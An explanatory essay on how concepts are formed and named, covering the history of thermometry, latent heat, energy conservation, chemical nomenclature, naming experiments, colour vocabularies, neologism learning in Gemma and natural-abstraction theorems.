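Learners also get scientific concepts in finished form. A ten-year-old can read a thermometer, but it took about 250 years to get from the first instruments that responded to heat and cold, around 1600, to a definition of temperature that didn't depend on how a particular substance behaves. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU's lecture notes on the book cover it chapter by chapter.

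The main obstacle to measuring temperature was circularity. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, someone has to compare its volume with its temperature at many points. That requires a thermometer, which relies on mercury or on another substance whose expansion would need the same test.

### Fixed points

The first thermometer makers needed reference points that were always at the same temperature, so that different makers could mark their instruments alike. They tried the first night frost, melting butter, the heat of human blood and the cellars of the Paris Observatory, among others. *The emergence of temperature scales* (Machin, 2026) shows a thermometer from 1754 with 18 different scales.

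A thermoscope is enough to test whether such a point is really fixed, so the test doesn't need a thermometer. A thermoscope is a tube of air or liquid with no numbers on it, which shows only whether one thing is hotter than another. If the liquid returns to the same mark every time the tube stands in melting ice, but not every time it stands in a cellar, melting ice is the better fixed point.

People could trust thermoscopes at first because they mostly agreed with touch. But a thermoscope can also correct touch. Someone who puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in a bowl of lukewarm water, will feel two different temperatures, while a thermoscope stays at the same mark all over the bowl. Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". People use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a new one, then use the new standard to correct the old one.

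Boiling water caused more trouble than ice. Researchers already knew that its temperature varies with air pressure, but pressure wasn't the only problem. When the Royal Society in London set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, the boiling points marked on even the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, had found that water warms by more than a degree between the first bubbles and a full boil. He suspected dissolved air, and spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, reports that the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. By 1869 another experimenter had heated liquid water to 200 °C.

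The committee solved the problem by putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. In 1842 François Marcet confirmed that even when water boiled at more than 105 °C, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C. The steam's steady temperature was partly luck. Around 1880 John Aitken found that dust-free steam can cool below its usual temperature without condensing, so the steam point had seemed fixed only because ordinary air is dusty and nobody had filtered it.

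### Separating heat from temperature

Until the middle of the eighteenth century, most researchers didn't clearly distinguish how hot a thing is from how much heat it contains. They thought that once ice had warmed to its melting point, a tiny amount of extra heat would melt all of it. Joseph Black, a chemist in Glasgow, noticed this couldn't be right, since snow lies on the ground long after the air has warmed above freezing. He had also read that when water that is still liquid below 32 °F suddenly freezes, its temperature jumps to 32 °F, and he asked where that heat came from.

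Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, describes how Black measured the heat that ice absorbs as it melts without getting hotter. In the 1760s, he hung equal weights of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. The water warmed by about 14 °F an hour, and the ice took about 10 hours to melt. If both absorbed heat at the same rate, melting the ice took as much heat as warming the same weight of water by 140 °F.

Black checked this by mixing equal weights of boiling water, at 212 °F, and ice, at 32 °F. The mixture ended up at 50 °F. The boiling water had cooled by 162 degrees and the melted ice had warmed by only 18, so melting accounted for the other 144. The average of Black's results is within about 2% of the modern value.

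Black also explained why water takes about twice as long to warm as the same volume of mercury. The accepted theory predicted the opposite: denser substances were supposed to warm more slowly, so mercury should have taken 13 or 14 times as long as water. Black concluded that each substance needs a characteristic amount of heat to warm by one degree. Researchers could now measure temperature and quantity of heat as separate things, even without agreeing on what heat is.

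### Regnault's comparisons

Calibrating thermometers at two fixed points doesn't ensure that they agree between those points. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all match at 0 °C and 100 °C, but when the mercury one reads 50 °C, the alcohol one reads 44 °C and the water one reads 26 °C.

De Luc looked for the best thermometer liquid by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should give a temperature exactly halfway between the two. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, the halfway point was 40. Mercury read 38.6 there, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he recommended mercury. But his method assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton thought it didn't, and nobody could check without a thermometer they already trusted.

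In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimenter, found a question he could answer without knowing the true temperature: do thermometers of the same type agree with each other? A thing can't have two temperatures at once, so if two mercury thermometers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The NYU notes give his results for mercury in two kinds of glass, in degrees centigrade:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
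|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The kind of glass therefore made a difference of 6.5 °C at the top of the range. Regnault then compared air thermometers filled to different densities, which agreed to within 0.3 °C up to about 340 °C.

This is good evidence against mercury thermometers but weaker evidence for air thermometers, because thermometers that agree with each other could all be wrong in the same way. Regnault was also lucky that his test gave a clear result. Two types might each have passed it and still disagreed with each other, or every type might have failed.

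Agreement between different methods was often the best evidence that a temperature measurement was right. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical thermometer. No one had validated any of them in such cold, but they all gave about −40 °C. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. Chang argues that the methods of Wedgwood's critics were each as poorly established as his own, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

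### Kelvin's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Regnault's work but wanted a scale that didn't depend on air or any other substance. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), he called the existing scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference".

Thomson based his solution on Sadi Carnot's theory of engines. Carnot, a French engineer, had argued in 1824 that the most work any engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures it runs between, whether it uses steam or air. Thomson therefore defined a degree as the drop in temperature over which one unit of heat yields a fixed amount of work. On this scale, 200° on the air thermometer was about 180°.

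Carnot had assumed that heat passes through an engine without being used up, like water flowing over a mill wheel. Thomson agreed in 1848 that turning heat into work was "probably impossible", though he mentioned in a footnote that James Joule of Manchester disagreed. By 1851 Joule had persuaded him. An engine that uses up some of its heat gives out less than it takes in, and in 1854 Thomson used this to redefine the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Suppose the engine takes in 400 units at the hotter temperature and gives out 300 at the temperature of melting ice, about 273 degrees above absolute zero. The hotter temperature is then 273 × 400/300 = 364 degrees above absolute zero, or about 91 °C.

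Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson had to connect the definition to a real instrument. An ideal gas would expand uniformly with temperature on the new scale, and its temperature would not change when it flowed through a narrow opening. Real gases usually cool slightly. Joule and Thomson measured this cooling and used it to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. The NYU notes list corrections of at most 0.41 °C between 0 and 300 °C.

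To calculate the corrections, Joule and Thomson had to use readings from thermometers they hadn't yet corrected. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier later showed that one could deal with this by treating the air thermometer as nearly right, calculating the corrections, recalibrating the instrument, and calculating them again. If the changes get smaller each time, and different gases converge on the same values, slight errors in the first readings don't matter much.

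### From living force to energy

The concept of energy began with a dispute about what stays the same when things move. René Descartes held that the total of mass times speed never changes. In 1686 Gottfried Leibniz replied with an argument about falling weights. Lifting 1 kilogram by 4 metres takes as much effort as lifting 4 kilograms by 1 metre, so the two weights should gain the same "force" when they fall back. The lighter one lands twice as fast. If the heavy weight's landing speed is 1, mass times speed is 2 for the light weight and 4 for the heavy one, but mass times speed squared is 4 for both. Leibniz called this quantity "living force".

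Both sides had found something useful. Mass times speed, with its direction included, became momentum, and half of the living force became kinetic energy. But living force seems to vanish when two lumps of clay collide and stop. By the late eighteenth century, mathematicians accepted its conservation only for certain systems without friction, such as planets in orbit. To extend it to other systems, they had to count the heat that friction and collisions produce, but many researchers believed that heat was a fluid, called caloric, that could not be created or destroyed.

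In the 1840s several people stated much more general laws of conservation. *Scientific and Technical Understanding of Energy* lists Robert Mayer, a ship's doctor, in 1842; Joule, a brewer turned physicist, and Ludvig Colding, an engineer in Copenhagen, in 1843; and Hermann von Helmholtz, a Prussian army surgeon, in 1847. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn added eight others who had grasped part of the idea. He suggested three causes: researchers knew of more and more ways to turn one force into another, many of them were interested in engines, and German philosophers of nature believed in a single indestructible force.

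According to *Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir, 2019), later historians rejected two of these causes. Researchers already knew of many such conversions in the late eighteenth century, and no important contributor was a follower of the German philosophers. Engines did matter to Joule, but not to Helmholtz.

Katzir also shows that scientists used the idea long before anyone had defined it. From the late 1810s, researchers such as Augustin Fresnel and André-Marie Ampère reached new results about light and electricity by assuming that some quantity stays constant or that nobody can get power from nothing. They called the quantity "force", "action", "motion" or "power", and often defined it only vaguely. Michael Faraday, for example, argued that the current from a battery must come from chemical changes inside it. Under the rival theory, contact between two metals was enough, so a battery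 would have produced work without using anything up.

### New names for a new chemistry

Chemists changed their names for substances and their theory together. In 1787 Antoine Lavoisier and three French colleagues published a new set of chemical names. Older names, such as "oil of vitriol" and "flowers of zinc", often came from a substance's appearance or origin. The new names gave its composition, so these two became "sulphuric acid" and "zinc oxide".

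Many chemists in Lavoisier's time thought a burning metal gives off a substance called phlogiston and leaves a simpler powder behind. Lavoisier thought the metal is the simpler substance and combines with a gas from the air. Believers in phlogiston had called this gas "dephlogisticated air", and Lavoisier named it "oxygen". Anyone who called the powder from burning zinc "zinc oxide" was therefore taking his side.

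The new names made it easy to say what reacts with what, but they also preserved Lavoisier's mistakes. "Oxygen" comes from the Greek for "acid-former", because he believed every acid contained it. Humphry Davy showed around 1810 that hydrochloric acid didn't, but by then the name was in general use. Lavoisier also included caloric in his table of elements.

Lavoisier was more relaxed about names that carried no theory. When he coined "calorimeter" for a device that measures heat, he admitted that the word mixed Latin with Greek, but he thought a clear idea mattered more than strict etymology.

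### Lakatos and the polyhedra

Mathematicians also revise concepts as they go. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this the subject of *Proofs and Refutations*, a classroom dialogue from the 1960s about Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, for solids with flat faces. Euler noticed the pattern around 1750, and mathematicians later offered proofs of it. Others then found solids that didn't fit:

| Solid | Corners − edges + faces |
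|---|---|
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 |
| Two triangular pyramids joined along an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 |

One response is to say that these are not really polyhedra and tighten the definition to exclude them, which Lakatos called "monster-barring". This saves the formula, but the next odd solid may require another change to the definition. A safer response is to limit the formula to solids without dents or holes, though it also holds for many solids with dents.

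Lakatos preferred to look for the step where the proof fails. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof removes one face of the solid, stretches the remaining surface flat, and counts what is left. This works for a cube, but the surface of a picture frame would tear. The formula therefore holds for solids whose surface stretches flat once a face is removed, as long as each face is a simple polygon. This concept is better than "polyhedron" for stating the theorem, but Euler had no reason to look for it. People found it by studying Cauchy's proof, which didn't exist yet, and counterexamples that nobody had thought of.

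### What held these concepts back

A lack of reliable instruments explains part of the delay. Black couldn't have measured the heat of melting without a fairly reliable thermometer, and Daniel Fahrenheit had begun selling these only about 40 years earlier. But McCaskey (2020), in *History of 'temperature'*, finds that the invention of the thermometer had little effect on what people meant by temperature, and that Fahrenheit's reliable instruments and Thomson's work on the scale mattered much more.

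Many of these concepts also had to change together. *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* (Votsis, 2025) describes how scientists split some concepts and merge others. Black split one idea of heat into two, and the physicists of the 1840s brought heat, motion and electricity under one law. Such changes are hard to make one at a time. Thomson couldn't adopt his second definition of temperature while he believed that engines leave the quantity of heat unchanged, and nobody could accept the conservation of energy and still hold that heat is always conserved on its own. One change may bring little benefit until the next is in place.

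Finally, the older concepts worked. Caloric explained why things expand when they warm up, and Carnot used the conservation of heat to reach a result about engines that physicists still accept. The theory also had failures, as when Lavoisier and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used one version to calculate absolute zero and got answers from −600 °C to −14,000 °C. But the rival theories of heat as motion were not much like the one physicists eventually accepted, and in 1800 it was reasonable to prefer caloric.

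### Does slow mean difficult?

These concepts may have taken a long time because few people were looking for them. In *Why everything might have taken so long* (2017), Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, lists possible reasons early invention was slow. One is that inventing is hard, partly because much of the work is posing the question. Someone who has never seen rope, for example, doesn't think of wanting any. Circumstances may also have slowed invention, since there were few people, they were busy, inventions brought benefits late if at all, and news of them didn't spread.

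Circumstances clearly affected how long temperature took. De Luc shook his flask while he went about his other business. Black taught his discovery to students but didn't publish it, and Johan Wilcke in Sweden rediscovered it almost 20 years later. When Thomson proposed his first scale, he had never seen Carnot's book, published 24 years earlier, and knew its argument only from another engineer's paper. Progress was much faster once steam engines made heat valuable. The French government paid for Regnault's measurements because they were important for engines, and Thomson proposed his second scale only seven years after they were published in 1847.

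The number of years is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Ten people working for 200 years put in as much time as 1,000 people working for two. But extra people help only with work they can do in parallel. Regnault needed reliable fixed points before he could compare thermometers, and Thomson needed Regnault's data. A larger and better-funded community would probably have shortened each stage, but it couldn't have done them all at once.

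Four people stated the conservation of energy within five years, which would be surprising if it had required a very rare insight. The difficulty more likely lay in the earlier work, which made the last step feasible for many capable people. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton drew a similar conclusion in *English Men of Science*, where he described discoveries as growing out of vague ideas that "float in conversation and literature" until someone sees them clearly.

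Some historians, however, deny that Kuhn's pioneers discovered the same thing, because the pioneers worked on different problems and meant different things by "force". *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from July 2026, extends the list to 20 people and finds that virtually all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their work. Mayer is the usual example of a neglected outsider. The University of Virginia's *The Discovery of Energy Conservation* says that his work went unnoticed for some years, but *Kuhn Revisited* argues that it was much better known than historians have thought. The more the pioneers learned from each other, the less their agreement shows about how easily each would have found the idea alone. There is also no count of the people who worked on the same problems and failed.

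Some of the delay is also hard to explain by circumstances. Counting the edges of a solid takes no instruments or money, and Greek mathematicians had studied the regular solids some 2,000 years before Euler, who seems to have been the first to give edges a name of their own. People had watched snow melt slowly for far longer before Black inferred that melting absorbs a lot of heat. Thomson had excellent data and strong reasons to get the theory of heat right, and he knew of Joule's experiments in 1848, but he still took about three years to accept that engines turn heat into work.

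## Why is it hard to define and name an idea you already have?

Physicists reasoned from the conservation of energy for decades before anyone defined energy. Similarly, people can easily apply everyday words but often can't define them.

Even a seemingly easy word like "bachelor" is hard to define. The obvious definition, "unmarried man", includes the Pope, whom few English speakers would call a bachelor. It also includes a man who has lived with the same partner for 30 years and raised children with her, who isn't clearly a bachelor either. Adding "who is free to marry" excludes the Pope but not the man with a long-term partner. Adding "and has no partner" excludes both, but also excludes a man of 25 who started seeing someone last month, whom most people would still call a bachelor. The definition also relies on "man" and "married", which have unclear cases of their own.

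The same problem arises in law. In 1949 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a statute that requires the death penalty for anyone who wilfully kills another person. Trapped explorers kill and eat one of their party to survive. Read literally, the statute would require death for them, for their executioner, and then for whoever executes the executioner. No judge would go that far, so even a strict judge has to consider what the law is for. Lawmakers often plan for hard cases by using words such as "reasonable", which leave the decision to a judge.

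### Conceptual engineering

Philosophers who practise conceptual engineering ask what a concept should be, rather than what people already mean by a word. Carnap's method is an early version, and it allows a concept to be replaced in different ways for different purposes. For example, a tax office can count every man without a legal spouse as a bachelor, including the Pope. A dating agency would exclude the Pope and probably unmarried men in long-term relationships. Both definitions suit their purposes, though neither matches the everyday meaning of the word.

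In *Conceptual Engineering*, Miller applies the idea to software, where programmers have to name nearly everything they make. He suggests that naming feels hard because whoever picks a name is also arguing for a concept. Suppose a shop's program uses "customer" for anyone who has bought something, and the shop now wants to email people who have only signed up for news. The programmers can stretch "customer" to cover them or add a new concept, "subscriber". Everyone who works on the program would have to learn the new concept, while stretching the old one lets them reuse what they know. But if other parts of the program assume that every customer has an address and a payment card, stretching the concept will cause errors.

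Miller thinks people who use someone else's concept often have a harder task than its creator. The code shows how programmers have used "customer" so far, but those uses fit many concepts, as the emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". Conceptual engineering makes definitions easier to find, because a definition only has to serve a stated purpose. But the definition's author still has to persuade other people to adopt it, and few have the authority that astronomers had over "planet".

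### How seldom people choose the same word

Even people who have the same thing in mind rarely choose the same name for it. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues studied the words people spontaneously use for things in five computing-related areas in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987). In every area, two people favoured the same word less than 20% of the time, so a newcomer who has to guess the one word a program's designer chose will fail more than 80% of the time.

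In one of the team's experiments, 48 secretarial and high school students wrote instructions for a typist who had to correct a marked-up text. Each kind of correction came up twice, and a student used the same main verb both times in only 34% of cases. Expertise didn't help. When cooking teachers chose words to index recipes for other experts, a pair of them picked the same first word 11% of the time. Novices choosing words for other novices matched 32% of the time, though each of these groups had only four people.

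Choosing the most popular word for each thing roughly doubled the success rate, but most guesses were still wrong. Accepting synonyms helps more. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that 20 synonyms per command raise the success rate to about 80%. But the same word can also fit several commands. In a program with 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time.

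### How programmers choose names

*How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) asked 234 programmers and students to name parts of imaginary programs, such as one about a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. Because people tend to copy words from a description they have just read, many participants read the descriptions in Hebrew and chose names in English.

The chance that two people choose the same name is p₁² + p₂² + …, where p₁ is the fraction of people who choose the first name, p₂ the fraction who choose the second, and so on. If 50% of people choose one name, 30% another and 20% a third, the chance is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%. The median across the study's 47 naming questions was 6.9%. The highest was 65%, for the maze itself, which 28 of 35 people gave the same name.

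Other researchers found similar rates with different methods. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021), which replaced key words in the descriptions with emojis, reports a median of 4.9%. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024), Alpern, Lazer and colleagues gave groups of 71 and 45 people short programs with meaningless names to replace, and found a median of 6.0%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because names that contain the same words in a different order can count as different.

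But people also disagreed about what a name should mention. Feitelson and colleagues describe naming as three choices: which concepts to include, which word to use for each, and how to put the words together. Alpern and colleagues asked participants to name the number of points for each correct answer in a program that scored a quiz. Of the names they gave, 95% mentioned the score, with words such as "score" or "points". Some people described it as the score for a question and others as the score for an answer, and only some mentioned that the answer had to be correct. They had all read the same code and had to decide which details mattered, which is also the hard part of making an abstraction.

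People are much better at understanding a name than at choosing the same name as each other. In the study by Feitelson and colleagues, 98 of 100 people agreed that a function called "arrangeFilesByName" sorts files. But people can also understand the same name in different ways. Given a function called "pay" that takes hours and a rate, 49 people thought it calculates a worker's wages and 36 thought it transfers the money. A programmer who guesses wrong could leave the workers unpaid or pay them twice.

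Naming also seems to be a skill that people can improve. When Feitelson and colleagues explained the three choices to a second group before they began, two judges preferred that group's names twice as often as the first group's. Alpern and colleagues also got better names this way, but telling people to use longer, more detailed names didn't work. So the benefit probably came from thinking about which concepts to include.

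### Agreeing on a name in conversation

In conversation, people can settle on a name together. Brennan describes experiments in which two people who couldn't see each other had to arrange identical sets of picture cards in the same order. When the cards showed several fish, a pair might settle on "the rainbow fish" for one of them. The next set had only one fish, so "the fish" would have been enough, but people kept the longer term unchanged about half the time. They were more likely to switch to the short word if they had a new partner.

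Brennan calls such an agreement a "conceptual pact", because the partners agree on how to think about the object as well as what to call it. In one study, people in different conversations chose the same term for the same common object only 10% of the time. A name that works well for the people who agreed on it can therefore be unhelpful to anyone who joins later.

People also adopt a computer's words. When users typed a question about someone's "college" and the system answered about a "school", they switched to the system's word at the next opportunity 37% of the time. If it first asked whether they meant "school", 94% switched.

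### Colour words

A community also has to decide how many distinctions to name. Researchers have studied this mostly with colour, because every language divides up the same range of visible shades.

Suppose a listener has to guess which of 64 equally likely colour chips a speaker is thinking of. If the language has only one colour word, hearing it gives the listener no information. Four words that each cover 16 chips carry 2 bits and leave 16 possibilities. A separate word for every chip carries 6 bits and identifies the chip exactly, but everyone has to learn 64 words. It also matters which chips share a word. Four words carry 2 bits whether each covers 16 neighbouring shades or 16 scattered ones, but a wrong guess will be close to the right colour if the shades are neighbours and could be far off if they are scattered.

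Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, turned this trade-off into a formula. The best vocabulary is the one that minimises

complexity − β × accuracy.

Complexity is how much information a word carries about the exact shade the speaker has in mind, and accuracy is how well the listener can reconstruct that shade. β sets how much weight accuracy gets relative to complexity. For each value of β, one can compute an ideal vocabulary and compare it with real ones. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that colour vocabularies across languages come close to the ideal, and that differences in β account for much of the variation between them.

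As β rises, the ideal vocabulary splits its categories into finer ones. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) reports that the order of the splits roughly matches the order in which anthropologists think languages add colour words. The theory also explains why inconsistent names for borderline shades can be efficient. If some speakers call teal "blue" and others "green", listeners lose little, because either word leads them to a nearby shade.

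The balance also depends on what people need to talk about. Karjus et al. (2021) describe the view that languages tend to lose distinctions in subjects their speakers rarely discuss and gain words where mistakes would matter.

This is good evidence that ordinary use can produce an efficient vocabulary without anyone designing it. It is weaker evidence about how people find new concepts in science or mathematics. Speakers can see all the colours before they have words for them, and they broadly agree on which shades are similar. Before Black's experiments, nobody had a comparable understanding of heat and temperature as two separate things.

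### Making words on purpose

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment, argues in *The possible shared Craft of deliberate Lexicogenesis* (2023) that people should deliberately create new words, which he calls "lexicogenesis", and get better at it together. He thinks people working out a difficult new idea need new language because a half-formed thought is easy to lose, and a word lets them return to it later and build on it.

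His most interesting argument is that survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that remain, can make our vocabulary look complete even if many useful ideas are missing from it. Useful ideas that never got a word tend to be forgotten, so the ones people remember are mostly those with words.

This is plausible but hard to test, because the lost ideas left no record. Other languages offer some indirect evidence. Dutch has the word "gezelligheid" for a warm, cosy, sociable atmosphere, and most English speakers probably never noticed that they lacked one. But such comparisons only reveal gaps that another language has already filled. The conservation of energy is one counterexample to the strongest version of the claim. It lasted for decades without a settled name, so an idea can survive without a good word of its own if people keep finding it useful.

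Benson-Tilsen suggests first checking whether a word already exists and whether a short phrase would do. If not, there are many ways to make a name, such as joining words ("waterfall"), blending them ("smog"), or giving an old word a new meaning (a computer "mouse"). The Hupa people of California used several methods when the Gold Rush of 1849 brought unfamiliar objects. They extended their word for a bow to cover rifles, and their word for a train or car means "by itself it runs around". In modern Hebrew, the word for an orange combines "apple" and "gold".

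These examples suggest that inventing a word is fairly easy once people notice they need one. Hupa speakers could see the train they needed a word for. The need is much harder to notice when the missing idea is a distinction nobody has drawn, and a list of ways to form words doesn't help much with that.

### New words for what machines have learned

Machine learning may be producing many concepts without names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that machines' concepts differ from people's, so existing words are often misleading labels for what a model has learned. If researchers call a pattern in a network "sentiment", for example, they may assume it matches the human concept, but if they used a new word they would remember to check.

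Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it. The researchers put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and pair each request with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. They then adjust the word's numbers until the model favours the first kind of answer. Since nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

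In one test, researchers asked Gemma, a language model from Google, to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would produce a given number within 10 tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so its chance of producing a given number within 100 tries was only about 20% on average. A new word trained to mean something like "give me a different answer" made its guesses much more varied.

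The researchers also tried to capture Gemma's own idea of a good answer with another word. They had Gemma score several of its answers to each question and trained the word on the best and worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused to give one. Refusals were often the answers it had scored lowest, so the word did capture something about its preferences. But the effect on its scores was small. Answers to "extremely good" requests averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" requests.

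Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked a newer version of Gemma what its new words meant. They had trained the model only on examples of each word's effect, without definitions. For a word trained on deliberately wrong answers, the model wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A model can easily make up a description that sounds right, so the researchers tested each one by putting it in place of the new word. If the description is accurate, it should change the model's answers in the same way. They measured how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples:

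| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some synonyms worked although they looked wrong, and the researchers call these "machine-only synonyms". In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median reply of Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

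Gemma had help with the long descriptions. It answered a list of questions about each word, and Gemini condensed the answers into an instruction. Gemini could also pick up clues from how Gemma wrote. The researchers suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma may have used often in its answers without mentioning it.

A high score also doesn't prove that a description has the same meaning as the word. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with things like a random word or a string of characters. Following it produces wrong answers, but so would following many other instructions. Many of the synonyms also seem to describe the existing word that each new word started from. Before training, the researchers gave each new word the numbers of either "accurate" or "single". Gemma's synonyms included "exact" and "precise" for the word for short answers, and "solitary" and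 "lone" for the word for frequent use of "like".

The larger limitation is that all seven concepts were human ones, chosen in advance and easy to describe in English. The closest to a machine concept was a separate word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples instead. So a trained word can convey a concept that is hard to get across with a few examples, but the researchers don't report a tested description of what that word means. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt acknowledges not knowing under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

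Communication also goes only one way so far, because the researchers let Gemma read the new words but not write them. It can't yet use one to show people something it has detected.

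## Does the world lead every learner to the same concepts?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed new words because they think machines' concepts differ from people's. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that much of this difference will disappear as machines improve. The hypothesis is that the information about a thing that still matters far away from it fits into a small summary, and that a wide variety of learners will end up using the same summaries.

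A box of gas is the simplest example. Its molecules collide so often that tiny measurement errors soon become large ones. Predicting the speed of one molecule tomorrow would require knowing the position and speed of every molecule with impossible precision. Without that knowledge, the best prediction depends only on the molecule's mass and the average energy of the gas. Even a far more intelligent predictor could do no better, because no concept between average energy and a perfect simulation would improve the prediction.

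In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that abstraction depends mostly on how the world is structured. He expects evolution and training to favour systems whose internal organisation reflects that structure. Even the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by tracking one summary of the molecules around it, namely whether their concentration is rising or falling as it swims.

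### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes part of this idea exact. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that knowing the value of Bob's latent would be enough to work out the value of hers, whatever latent he uses.

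They answer that Alice's latent must meet two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the two parts are independent given the latent, so someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. The second, redundancy, is that either part alone is enough to recover the latent. A latent that meets both is called a natural latent.

Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and that she initially considers every bias (probability of heads) from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she gets 900 heads in the first batch, she should expect about 900 in the second. But if she already knows that the bias is 0.9, the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. The bias therefore meets the first condition exactly. It meets the second only roughly, because she can usually estimate the bias from 1,000 flips only to within about three percentage points.

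A cruder summary is whether most of the flips in a batch were heads. The majority is the same in both batches about 98% of the time and differs mainly when the coin is nearly fair. After seeing only the second batch, Carol has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. So the majority nearly meets the second condition, but it fails the first. If Carol knows only that most flips were heads, learning that the first batch had 900 heads still makes her expect about 900 in the second, rather than 600.

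Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any latent that meets the first condition determines any latent that meets the second. Anything Carol can learn from either batch alone must be part of what connects the batches, and a latent that makes them independent captures the whole connection. The theorem also covers approximate cases by adding up the errors, so here someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits (2 × 0.058) of uncertainty about the majority.

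So if Alice's latent is natural, any latent of Bob's that makes the two parts independent determines it. The second theorem shows that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the complete list of flips in the first batch as his latent, which makes the batches independent because someone who knows the list has nothing more to learn about that batch. He could also use the list for the second batch. For Bob's latent to determine hers in both cases, Alice needs a latent that she can recover from either batch alone, which is the second condition.

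The theorems assume that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and that Bob's latent explains the whole connection between the parts. A natural latent also may not exist. An exact one exists only if the two parts always agree on some quantity and are otherwise unrelated, so the useful cases are approximate. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and chunks far enough apart have almost nothing else in common.

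### How much the theorems establish

An earlier theorem of Wentworth's held only for infinitely many variables, so it was hard to apply to things like windows, which are finite in number. The 2025 theorems avoid this problem because they work with as few as two parts and bound the error. But they assume a natural latent exists, and don't explain why windows or trees should have one or how hard it would be to find. Loosening the conditions enough to include windows may also allow a great many natural latents, and a learner's design and goals could determine which of them it learns.

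"Determines" is also a weak word here. Bob's list of 1,000 flips determines whether most were heads, but Bob may never have thought of counting them, so he can have the information without having the concept. The theorems guarantee that a translation from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but the translation could take an enormous amount of computation.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conjecture from experiments. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they propose that neural networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world.

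Huh and colleagues compared networks by which items each one encodes similarly, because each network has its own dimensions and the internal numbers can't be compared directly. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the 10 others that a vision model encoded most similarly, and the 10 captions that a language model encoded most similarly to the picture's own caption. If three of those captions belong to the 10 similar pictures, the picture scores 0.3. The two models' score is the average over all pictures. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

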